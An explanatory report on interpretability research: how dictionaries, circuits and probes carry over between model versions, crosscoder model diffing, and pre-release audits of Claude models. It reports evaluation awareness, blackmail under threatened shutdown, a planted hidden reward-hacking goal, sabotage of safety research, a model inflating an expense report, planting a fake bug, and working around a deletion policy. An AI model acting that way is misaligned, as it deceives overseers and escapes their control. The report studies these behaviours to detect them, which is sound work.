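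A new name doesn't always mean a new model. The Indian Express reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model and differ in their safety restrictions and availability. Most findings about one should therefore hold for the other. Anthropic doesn't state in its notes which of its other releases share a base model, so outside researchers can't tell from a version number how much of their work is still valid.

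### A fine-tuned version of the same model

Developers train a base model only to predict text. They usually turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of selected examples. In *SAEs Usually Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained a dictionary with about 131,000 latents on a middle layer of Mistral-7B, an open model, and another on the same layer of its chat version. They then tried each dictionary on the other model.

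The base model's dictionary worked nearly as well on the chat model as the chat model's own. The chat model's prediction loss was 1.70 with its original activations, 1.78 when reconstructions from its own dictionary replaced them, and 1.80 with reconstructions from the base model's dictionary. The gap in variance explained was wider, with 69 percent for the chat model's dictionary and 61 percent for the base model's. Results were similar for a small Qwen model.

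These figures leave out the less than 1 percent of activations that are unusually large, mostly at the start of a text. The base model's dictionary reconstructs these very badly, and the errors spread to the rest of the text. Kissane and colleagues solved this by training the dictionary on 5 million more tokens. It then reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million. If updating a full set of million-latent dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B took the same fraction of the original training, it would use about 0.01 percent of the model's training compute, compared with 1.5 percent for training them from scratch.

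The transfer failed on a third model, the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during fine-tuning. A team that has the weights from before and after fine-tuning could measure this change with little compute to find out whether an old dictionary is worth trying.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the old labels still fit, and Kissane and colleagues did not test how interpretable the updated latents were. An average over ordinary text can also hide rare but important changes. If fine-tuning adds a behavior that appears in one conversation in a thousand, a dictionary with no latent for it could still score almost perfectly. The post also doesn't explain why chat models refuse requests that base models don't, when their activations are so similar. Fine-tuning may change how a model uses its features more than it changes the features themselves. In that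 case, some of the old circuits would no longer be accurate even though the old dictionary still was.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested circuits directly. They gave Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, sentences that put objects into seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q") and then asked what one of the boxes contained. They used the method Wang and colleagues had applied to GPT-2 small and found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The first three groups work out where the right box appears in the text and pass that position to the last group, which uses it to look up the object.

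They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, and measured how often the circuit alone gave the right answer. Random guessing would be right 14 percent of the time.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the old circuit alone | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 100% |
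| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a method that adjusts few weights | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, adjusting all the weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

These are strong results for the old circuit, since random sets of heads of the same size got almost nothing right. Its heads also did the same jobs in all four models. When the researchers copied activations from the fine-tuned circuits into the original Llama-7B, the model got better at the task. They traced most of the improvement to more accurate information about position.

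But when they searched for the circuit from scratch in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including roughly all of the original 72. An analyst who relied on the old explanation would have been right about the main mechanism but missed about a hundred heads that fine-tuning had added to it.

A test like this keeps an explanation up to date with little labor. Finding the circuit and working out what its heads do takes a lot of work, but checking it on a new version takes only a few hundred prompts, and an analyst needs to return to it only if the share preserved has fallen. However, the test can't reveal a new circuit. Llama-7B could already track objects in boxes before fine-tuning, whereas the tendencies that worry safety researchers may first appear during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning in this study was also light by current standards, and heavier training may well preserve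 less.

### A larger model of the same family

A larger model has more layers and attention heads than its smaller relative, so "the third head in layer 21" no longer refers to the same thing. The algorithm for a task may still carry over. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) argues that explanations of circuits hold up as a model trains and across model sizes. If so, an analyst who moves to a larger model starts with a good guess about how it performs a task, but still has to find the components that perform it.

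Features can move between models more directly. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learn a map that converts one model's activations into another's. The map is affine, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a table of numbers A and adds a constant c:

x(large) ≈ A · x(small) + c

If a latent has the direction d in the small model, its direction in the large one should be about A · d, so researchers can convert a whole dictionary at once. The map A is much smaller than the dictionary they would otherwise have to train. If activations have 2,000 numbers in the small model and 5,000 in the large one, A has 10 million entries, while a dictionary with a million latents for the large model has about 10 billion.

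Chen and colleagues found that small and large models organize their activations in very similar ways. Training the larger model's dictionary could cost half as much if it started from a converted smaller-model dictionary instead of random numbers. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the saving from updating a dictionary after fine-tuning. Features also differ in how well they transfer. Those about meaning behaved noticeably differently from those about the structure of a text, while some kinds of functional features kept their roles.

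A converted dictionary can't contain a concept that only the larger model has. In the example above, all the converted directions also lie within a 2,000-dimensional part of a 5,000-dimensional space, and only further training can extend the dictionary to the rest. The method therefore saves the most work on concepts researchers had already found in the smaller model, but a safety team wants to know what the larger model has newly learned.

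Converted probes also recovered much of the performance of probes trained on the target model. But conversion saves little for a single probe, because training a new one on Gemma 3 27B takes a couple of minutes on one chip if the team has kept its labeled examples. Those examples don't depend on any model, so they are one of the few assets in interpretability that stay useful when the model changes. The only other work is measuring the probe's error rate again for each new version.

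### The same model, two different dictionaries

Retraining a dictionary can invalidate its list of labeled latents even if the model hasn't changed. Training starts from random numbers, and two dictionaries that differ only in those numbers often end up with different latents. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measure how similar two dictionaries are by matching each latent in one to the latent in the other that points in the most similar direction, then averaging these similarities. A score of 1 means the two dictionaries match completely.

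Dictionaries agree poorly with each other because many different ones can reconstruct the activations about equally well. For example, one may have a single latent for legal text where another has separate latents for contracts and court rulings. Both can be reasonable, but a label written for the first dictionary's latent won't exactly fit either latent in the second.

Finding the pairs takes little compute. For a layer of Gemma 3 27B, one H100 would need about half a minute to compare every latent in one dictionary of a million with every latent in another of the same size. Labels for the matched latents can then be copied to the new list. Automated relabeling of the rest is also affordable, at about $13,000 per million latents by the earlier estimate. Manual work is harder to replace. If an analyst has spent a week establishing what one latent does, or a company uses that latent as an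 alarm, it is a real loss when the latent doesn't reappear.

Instability also makes it harder to compare two models. Suppose a team trains one dictionary on the old version and another on the new one, and finds that 30 percent of the latents have no counterpart. It can't conclude that 30 percent of the features are new, because two dictionaries for the old version might have differed just as much. The team would have to train a second dictionary on the old version and compare it with the first to find out.

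Brzozowski and Chung propose a partial remedy. Each latent has one direction for detecting its concept and another for writing the concept into the reconstruction, and in ordinary training these can become less aligned. They force the inner product of each latent's two directions to equal 1. This made dictionaries from different random starts more alike and almost eliminated dead latents, without extra computation. They tested it on one layer each of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and Gemma 2 2B, so it is unclear how much it would help on large models.

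A simpler way to keep a list in order is to start each new dictionary from the previous one, as Kissane and colleagues did for the chat model. Most latents should then stay near their old directions and keep their places in the list. But agreement between the two dictionaries is no longer good evidence that the latents are right, because it may come from the shared starting point. Brzozowski and Chung attribute another method's apparent stability to the same cause. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence alone does not validate a latent's meaning, so even a latent that reappears from independent starts may have the wrong label.

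### One dictionary for two models

Researchers call the study of what changed between two models model diffing. The aim is to examine only the differences, and a crosscoder is one way to find them. It is a dictionary trained on two models at once, so that there are no separate dictionaries to match up. The crosscoder receives both models' activations for the same text and computes one list of values f₁, f₂ and so on. Each latent has one direction in model A and another in model B:

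x̂(A) = b(A) + Σ fᵢ · dᵢ(A)

x̂(B) = b(B) + Σ fᵢ · dᵢ(B)

If both directions have a substantial length, the two models share the concept. If the length of dᵢ(A) is close to zero, the concept seems to exist only in model B. When B is a fine-tuned version of A, analysts can skip the shared latents and study those that seem specific to B.

Unfortunately, some of the latents that look new are not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two causes, both of which arise from the penalty that keeps most latents at zero. In crosscoders this penalty is usually

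Σ fᵢ · (‖dᵢ(A)‖ + ‖dᵢ(B)‖)

The first artifact is complete shrinkage, in which training shrinks the base model's direction for a concept to zero even though the base model uses it. This can happen when the concept matters a lot in the chat model but only a little in the base model, because removing the base direction then lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error.

The second is latent decoupling, in which a latent that belongs only to the chat model represents a concept that the base model encodes with other latents. The penalty doesn't prevent this. A shared latent with a value of 5 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. If the crosscoder splits it into one latent for each model, the total penalty is still 5 + 5 = 10, but the concept now looks like one that the chat model gained and another that it lost.

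The remedy is to replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. BatchTopK, for example, keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. With this limit, shortening a direction has no benefit, and splitting a shared concept uses two of the allowed active latents instead of one.

False differences mainly waste analysts' time. Missing a real difference is more dangerous, and it is likely when fine-tuning changes only a narrow kind of behavior. Almost all the activations are then the same in both models, so a crosscoder can reconstruct them well without any latent that represents the change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a term to the training loss that prioritizes directions that differ between the two models.

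They tested this on ten models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Some had learned false facts, while others gave hints about a secret word, had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, or misbehaved broadly after narrow training. The new crosscoder reliably found latents that caused these behaviors, and the researchers could use those latents to reduce the behaviors. It did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders but only as well as methods that don't use them. A team that just wants to know whether fine-tuning has introduced such a peculiarity may therefore not need a dictionary. Like other tests that use planted flaws, this one doesn't show how many unplanted changes the method would miss.

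### A new architecture or new training data

When the new model comes from another company, or has a new architecture and was trained on new text, its layers and heads don't correspond to the old model's. It may also split text into different tokens. Of the three cases, this one has the least evidence.

Crosscoders can still compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek adapted. For each comparison, the researchers lined up the two models' tokens and trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers. When a latent seemed relevant to a difference in behavior, they strengthened or weakened it to see whether the behavior changed.

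Training a crosscoder on 100 million tokens takes about a fortieth as much compute as training an ordinary dictionary of the same length on 8 billion tokens, as in the Gemma example. The crosscoder needs about twice as much compute per token, because each latent needs a direction in both models, but it uses only an eightieth as many tokens. So little text leaves out many rare concepts, and ordinary testing is also most likely to overlook rare differences between the models.

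Ideas about mechanisms transfer between models better than dictionaries do. Prakash and colleagues point out that the last group of heads in Llama-7B resembles the one Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla, a model from a different company that was ten times as large. In both models, the final heads attend directly to the answer and copy it. An analyst can use this as a first guess but has to rerun the experiments, because familiar heads may do a different job, as the induction heads did in the "Mary" circuit.

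The parts that don't carry over may also be harder to interpret. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, the neurons without counterparts in other models were the ones that became less clear as vision models grew. If frontier language models follow the same pattern, the work that has to be redone for a new model will be harder than the work that carries over.

### Carrying coverage forward

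These results mean that the share of a new model that old findings already explain, k in the first section's formula c = k + sT/W, depends on the kind of release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers can explain 5 percent of a model between one release and the next. Of what they have explained, 90 percent carries over to a fine-tuned version but only 30 percent to a new base model. Starting from nothing, coverage rises from 5 to 23 percent over six versions of one base model, falls to 12 percent when a new base model arrives, and rises to 28 percent over the next five versions. The fourth premise of the argument from cost, that findings lose much of their value when a model is replaced, would then be mostly false for fine-tuned versions and mostly true for new base models.

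If auditors find no hidden goal in one version, they can't rely on that result once the developer trains the model further, even if nearly all the old circuits survive. A model that misbehaves broadly after narrow training still has most of its old features. Researchers can therefore reuse a description of what a model does much more safely than a conclusion about what it doesn't do.

| New release | What carries over | What researchers must recheck | What they must redo |
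|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version of the same base model | Most of the dictionary and the main parts of known circuits, unless the weights changed a lot | Labels, error rates of probes, how much of each behavior the old circuit still explains | A short update of the dictionary, and the search for anything fine-tuning added |
| Larger model of the same family | Labeled examples, descriptions of algorithms, and a converted dictionary as a starting point | Converted latents and probes, and whether the same algorithm is at work | About half of the dictionary training, the location of each circuit, and the search for new features and dangers |
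| New architecture or training data | Software, labeled examples and guesses about mechanisms | Whether known mechanisms exist in the new model | Dictionary, labels, probes, circuits and the whole safety audit |

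## What do developers manage to do before a model is released?

Developers can do some interpretability work before they release a model. Since September 2025, Anthropic has published findings about the internals of several frontier models on the day it released them. The findings address specific questions, such as whether a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognizes that it is being tested. However, each audit covers a small part of the model, and almost all the evidence comes from the company that built it.

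### How Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5

AI developers usually release each major model with a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and safety tests. Most of these tests cover only what the model writes or does. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers also looked inside the model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* says that, to Anthropic's knowledge, this was the first such audit of a frontier language model. *AI safety at the frontier* (2025), a research newsletter, also credits the card with introducing interpretability audits.

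The researchers concentrated on evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes a test and adjusts its behavior. During training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun to remark more often that a situation looked like a test. A model rarely does anything harmful after making this remark, so tests may make it look safer than it would be with real users. Researchers can discard conversations in which a model mentions a test, but this doesn't help if it sometimes recognizes one without saying so.

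To look for unspoken recognition, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The autoencoder also worked on other snapshots, so they could compare an early one with the finished model. For several sets of prompts, they ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activation had increased between the two.

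Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had increased most on tests of misbehavior. One of them fires on false statements and invented terms, and makes the model more likely to write words such as "fake" and "fraud". On one set of tests, the researchers measured activations only while the model read the prompt, so the increase couldn't come only from the model's own remarks about tests. The features' activation had hardly changed on ordinary documents.

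A feature can grow stronger without affecting what the model does, so the researchers suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations and watched how its behavior changed. Ten were features from the dictionary. The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional". Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's gives a direction that should represent the difference between them.

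They tried this on 100 scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. Without any intervention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the scenario a test more than 80 percent of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it say this less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually in 5 percent of the scenarios or fewer and at most in 8 or 9 percent. When the researchers disturbed the model equally strongly along ten randomly chosen features, it never misbehaved, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the misbehavior.

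In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works for a company and has improperly shared its techniques with students. A compliance scan may soon expose this, but during a maintenance window the model could delete the evidence without leaving a record. It normally refuses to delete it. When the researchers suppressed the direction that separates testing from ordinary conversation, the model finished its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that it had recognized the test without saying so and that this contributed to its refusal. But the altered model also didn't reason aloud about the deletion, so suppressing the direction may just have made it think less carefully.

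Suppression raised misbehavior from zero to a few percent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehavior stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. Even the worst results were no worse than those of the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 percent of the tempting scenarios and over 40 percent of the sabotage ones.

An intervention can show that a direction can affect behavior, but not how much it normally does. To estimate that, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot, because the final model produced too few responses that didn't mention a test. Among the responses that didn't mention one, four of the features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned.

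Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests explains part of the model's improvement over its predecessors, but not all of it. No features for deception or secrecy had grown noticeably during training, although the company calls these experiments "far from airtight". It suspects that the effect is harmless and that recognizing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. The researchers answered this question, which matters for a release, with a dictionary for one layer and a handful of features. They don't say how many hours or how much computing it took. Anthropic chose the release's safeguards based on other evidence, mainly tests of whether the model had dangerous abilities.

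### Later audits and their effect on releases

Anthropic recommended making such audits a standard part of safety testing before a release, and it has used internal methods on many of its later models.

| Model | Internal methods | Main finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sept. 2025 | Dictionary for one layer, suppression of directions | Recognizing tests restrains some misbehavior | Anthropic called for more realistic tests |
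| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb. 2026 | Natural language autoencoder, suppression of directions | An early version took English speakers for Russians, and suppressing recognition of tests modestly raised misuse | The team found faulty training data |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Dictionary for one layer | Features for manipulation, avoiding suspicion and guilt | Anthropic used features to monitor training |
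| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Suppression of directions | Deception rose more than in earlier models | Anthropic released the model with the question still open |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Natural language autoencoder | The model recognizes that some of its destructive actions are transgressive | Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment very low |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Natural language autoencoder | The model sometimes thinks about a grader that nobody mentioned | Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment very low |

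Suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 mainly made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, according to the system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic couldn't tell whether this would matter outside tests. The model may recognize misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case that suspicion would also protect against misuse in real conversations.

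With Mythos Preview, Anthropic began using features during training, when problems are easier to fix, as well as after it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of online notes on the system card, reports that the company trained a dictionary of features about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. *Section 4b* of the notes describes an automated system that regularly sampled training transcripts and checked them for features related to deception, evaluation awareness and distress.

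The Opus 4.7 audit is the best example of a worrying result found before a release. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that suppressing the model's evaluation awareness increased deceptive behavior more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said that this needed further work, and it released the model before it had explained the result or fully resolved the issue. It had also asked Mythos Preview to review a nearly final draft of the alignment section. Mythos Preview commented that the assessment was done under time pressure and that questions about evaluation awareness remained open, and Anthropic broadly agreed.

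Developers have little reason to expect more time before future releases. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days apart. Developers may also increasingly need evidence from a model's internals. Anthropic found the written reasoning of Mythos 5 somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, so people can rely less on reading it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how the company saves labor. A Claude-based investigator receives a transcript and the natural language autoencoder's description of the activations at each token, and looks for places where the descriptions contradict the model's stated reasoning or include information the model doesn't reveal. Claude then groups the findings from many transcripts, and people review the result.

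In one case, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. At the same point, the autoencoder's text included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the inflated total without a note. In another case, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows from a company's database, and it used a workaround to delete them. Just before it did, the autoencoder's text suggested that the model believed the user had approved the deletion, but the user had not.

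An investigator reading only the transcripts would have seen the mistakes but could easily have missed these possible reasons for them. However, natural language autoencoders sometimes make false claims, and Anthropic describes no interventions to confirm these two readings. A more serious limitation is that the investigator examined transcripts that Anthropic's behavioral monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so it was unlikely to discover a hidden goal in a model that behaved well whenever someone was watching.

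Most of the activations also came from an earlier snapshot. Using a snapshot gives researchers more time before the release, but they then partly audit a different model from the one people will use. As with fine-tuned versions, findings about what the model represents are more likely to carry over to the final version than a failure to find something dangerous.

There is little sign that internal findings changed Anthropic's overall judgment of a model. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low for Mythos 5, although Anthropic (2026) at first printed "low" by mistake in the summary of the model's card. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in an August 2026 risk report, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It did so because it was less certain after disclosing incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the change came from what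 models had done. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5. In November it did the same for the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Goel in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*.

The investigation of Opus 4.6's Russian replies is a better example of practical influence. Evidence from the model's internals helped researchers trace a known problem to faulty training data before the release. This achieves less than certifying a model as safe, but the methods can already do it in the time available.

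### Could the Jacobian lens make audits faster?

The Jacobian lens, Anthropic's method of July 2026 for turning an activation into a ranked list of words, may suit short deadlines better than a dictionary does. In symbols, its matrix for a layer is

J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t), for t′ at or after t

Here h is an activation, and the average covers the prompts and the positions within them. The lens then gives every word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary a score:

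scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the table of weights the model uses to turn its final activations into words, norm is its usual rescaling step, and softmax converts the results into probabilities. Averaging is important because a change may promote a word for reasons specific to one sentence. The average reflects a more general tendency to express a concept.

The lens needs little computing for a new model. Gemma 3 27B's activations contain 5,376 numbers. Computing J directly takes one backward pass through the model for each of them. With 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, that comes to

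5,376 × 2 × 27,000,000,000 × 100,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One H100 chip could do this in about 20 hours at 40 percent of its peak speed, and the same passes supply the matrices for all the layers. The work would take about a thirtieth of the compute needed for a million-latent dictionary for one layer. Longer prompts would take proportionally more compute. Nobody has to label anything, because the output is already in words.

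The compute is low partly because the lens captures only a small part of what the model represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the part of the activations the lens can read never accounted for more than 10 percent of their variance. But this part has an unusually large influence on what the model can report. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a readable part and the rest. Swapping only the readable part for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped only the rest.

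The researchers also returned to evaluation awareness, using a scenario in which the model learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading the emails, before it wrote anything, the lens displayed "leverage" and later "threat" and "survival". It also displayed "fake" and "fictional". Without intervention, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", the model attempted blackmail in 13 trials, or 7 percent, and called the situation a test in 3 percent of trials, down from 71 percent.

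The September 2025 audit had reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In both studies, the altered model still behaved well most of the time. But both studies come from Anthropic and concern the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a replication by another group would be.

The lens also worked well on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this goal. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the list at the start of its answers, even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal. The logit lens, an older and simpler method that applies W without J, found neither word in the model with the hidden goal. An auditor could therefore use the newer lens to screen for such a goal with ordinary prompts. However, the researchers warn that misbehavior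 might become automatic with enough practice and bypass the part of the model that the lens can read.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic has used the lens before a release. Some of the paper's examples come from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model fails to find a bug in some code and decides to plant a fake one. The lens displays "panic" as the model changes its plan, and "fake" before the model writes any such word. But the paper came out five months after that model, and the researchers may have applied the lens to the transcripts afterward. Claude Opus 5 was released the same month as the paper, and the account of its audit describes the natural language autoencoder but doesn't mention the lens.

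### Probes that run all the time

Probes can remain useful after a release because a developer can apply them to every request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind describes using them to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every prompt. A probe takes far less computing because it reuses the activations Gemini already produces while processing the prompt.

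A simple probe is much cheaper to run than a separate monitor. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, processing a billion tokens with a model the size of Gemma 3 27B costs about $94. A monitor with a tenth as many parameters would add about $9, and a simple probe would add far less than a cent.

Accuracy is the harder problem. Google DeepMind found that probes trained on short texts didn't work reliably on long ones. This weakness matters more as people give models whole codebases and long histories of an agent's work. A developer can train the probe on long examples too, but can't be sure it has anticipated every other change in how people use the model.

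False alarms also matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and that a probe catches 90 percent of attacks but also flags one harmless prompt in 1,000. Out of a million prompts, it would flag 90 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests. Blocking all of them would annoy many users. The developer could instead have a language model, which is more expensive to run, recheck only the flagged prompts, or about 0.1 percent of the traffic. The recheck wouldn't catch the ten attacks that the probe missed.

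Of the methods discussed here, probes fit best into a release schedule, since a developer that has kept its labeled examples can train a new probe in minutes and test it before launch. Probes also clearly affect the product, because they help decide which requests the model answers, but they provide almost no information about the model's own goals.

OpenAI's best-known interpretability results are less closely tied to its releases. The dictionary for GPT-4 appeared 15 months after the model, and the weight-sparse models are for research rather than products. The company may still use interpretability methods in its own testing, but these two studies don't show how much those methods contribute to release decisions.

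### What outsiders can check

Dictionaries, probes and the Jacobian lens all require a model's activations, so outside evaluators who can only send prompts can't use them. These evaluators have to judge the model by its answers, and by its written reasoning if the developer shares it. Anthropic (2026) nevertheless says that evaluators' findings contribute to its launch decisions. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it let them test different versions of the model, including ones not trained to refuse harmful requests.

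The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Opus 5 would sabotage safety research. Anthropic reports that the model actively continued compromising the research in 2 of 1,482 samples, or about 0.1 percent, compared with 13.6 percent for Mythos 5. AISI also found discrepancies between the model's reasoning and its output at a rate of 1.6 percent, compared with 15.6 percent for Mythos 5.

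If those samples were typical of real use, the true rate of sabotage would almost certainly be below half a percent. But AISI points out that all the models can distinguish its tests from real use when asked, and that it can't be sure whether a model acts on this without saying so. More samples of the same kind wouldn't remove this doubt. Anthropic tried to address this problem with its interventions on earlier models, which required access to the models' internals.

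Some investigations need less access. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also compared the scores that two models give to each possible next word and exaggerated the difference:

amplified scores = new model + α × (new model − old model)

Setting α to 0 gives the new model unchanged, and setting it to 1 doubles the difference from the old one. When the researchers amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the resulting text more often mentioned being in a test, and often did so earlier. An outside evaluator could repeat this without access to activations if the developer provided both models' full scores. The method can bring out rare tendencies, but it doesn't identify the features that cause them.

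Outsiders can also test the methods on open models. Neuronpedia provides Jacobian lens readings for some of these models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment on its paper. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they included the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness had inspired much of the paper.

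Such checks can show that a method works, but they can't confirm what Anthropic reports about a particular version of Claude. To do that, an evaluator would need the model's weights, or would have to choose the prompts and features while Anthropic's staff ran the experiments.

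## Will the methods mature before the most powerful models arrive?

Interpretability will probably not be able to check powerful AI reliably if such AI arrives within the next two years, but the methods may well be ready if it arrives in the mid-2030s. AI systems that do research could speed up both interpretability and the development of new models, but they would let interpretability catch up only if they sped it up much more.

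### Two dates and a gap

Pre-release audits over the past year have addressed specific questions about individual models. In April 2025, Amodei described a more ambitious goal, an "MRI for AI" that would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problems in a state-of-the-art model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having it within 5 to 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035.

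Amodei worried that this would be too late, because a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defines this "country" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The model could work on its own for days or weeks, and its owner could run millions of copies at once.

The timeline argument compares the two dates:

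gap = year the methods mature − year powerful AI arrives

Amodei's figures give a gap of between three years (2030 minus 2027) and nine (2035 minus 2026). This probably exaggerates the gap, because "as soon as 2026 or 2027" is the early end of his forecast for AI, whereas his bet gives dates by which he was confident that interpretability would succeed. In September 2026, Amodei still treated critical levels of capability as being in the future (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

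Amodei says interpretability is in a race with increasingly powerful models, but not an all-or-nothing one, because every advance makes some problems easier to diagnose. A method that found half of a model's flaws in 2028 would be useful even if the other half weren't found until 2033.

### What became of the 2027 goal

Amodei's 2025 essay also gives a much earlier date, 2027, as Anthropic's goal for when interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems." A company may set a goal that it has a good chance of missing, so this date isn't a forecast. The goal may also have been easier to reach than the MRI, which Amodei wanted to work on very advanced AI.

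Anthropic publishes its main safety goals, with deadlines, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). The October 19, 2026 version has no deadline for interpretability and doesn't mention the 2027 goal, although Anthropic leaves some details out of the public version.

Until that day, the roadmap had included a more modest goal, now listed in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). By October 1, 2026, the company wanted to be using interpretability in its alignment assessments in a way that produced "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had high confidence in the other parts of these assessments but only moderate confidence in the interpretability part. One reason Anthropic gave was that applying interpretability techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

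When Anthropic retired the goal, it said it wanted to spend more time considering which goals are most effective for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence, but it did not say in this update how much that evidence had added to behavioral tests. It had also tested its assessments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic therefore uses interpretability routinely but is still a long way from using it to reliably detect most problems.

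Amodei remains positive about the research itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he reports "a great deal of progress" in looking inside models (quoted in Lockwood, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*).

In the roadmap, Anthropic also considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including teams that develop AI. It expects to be consistently carrying out systematic alignment audits by then, although it has retired the goal that described them.

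### How the answer depends on the forecast

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further off, but that there was a very strong chance it would arrive within a few years. In another essay, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws held for only another year or two.

Opinions outside the companies have changed a great deal. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls researching why people's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were getting longer, but the trend reversed as he finished. One of his examples is the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 still thought AGI would take another decade. Wiblin also gives four reasons why long timelines remain possible.

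METR's time horizons give a rough but less subjective date. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from the 16 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. At one doubling every four and a half months, AI systems would succeed at year-long software tasks half the time by late 2028. The date would be late 2027 at the fastest rate METR has published, one doubling every 89 days, and spring 2030 at the older rate of one every seven months. But these dates extrapolate beyond what METR's tasks can measure, and Amodei's definition requires far more than succeeding at software projects half the time.

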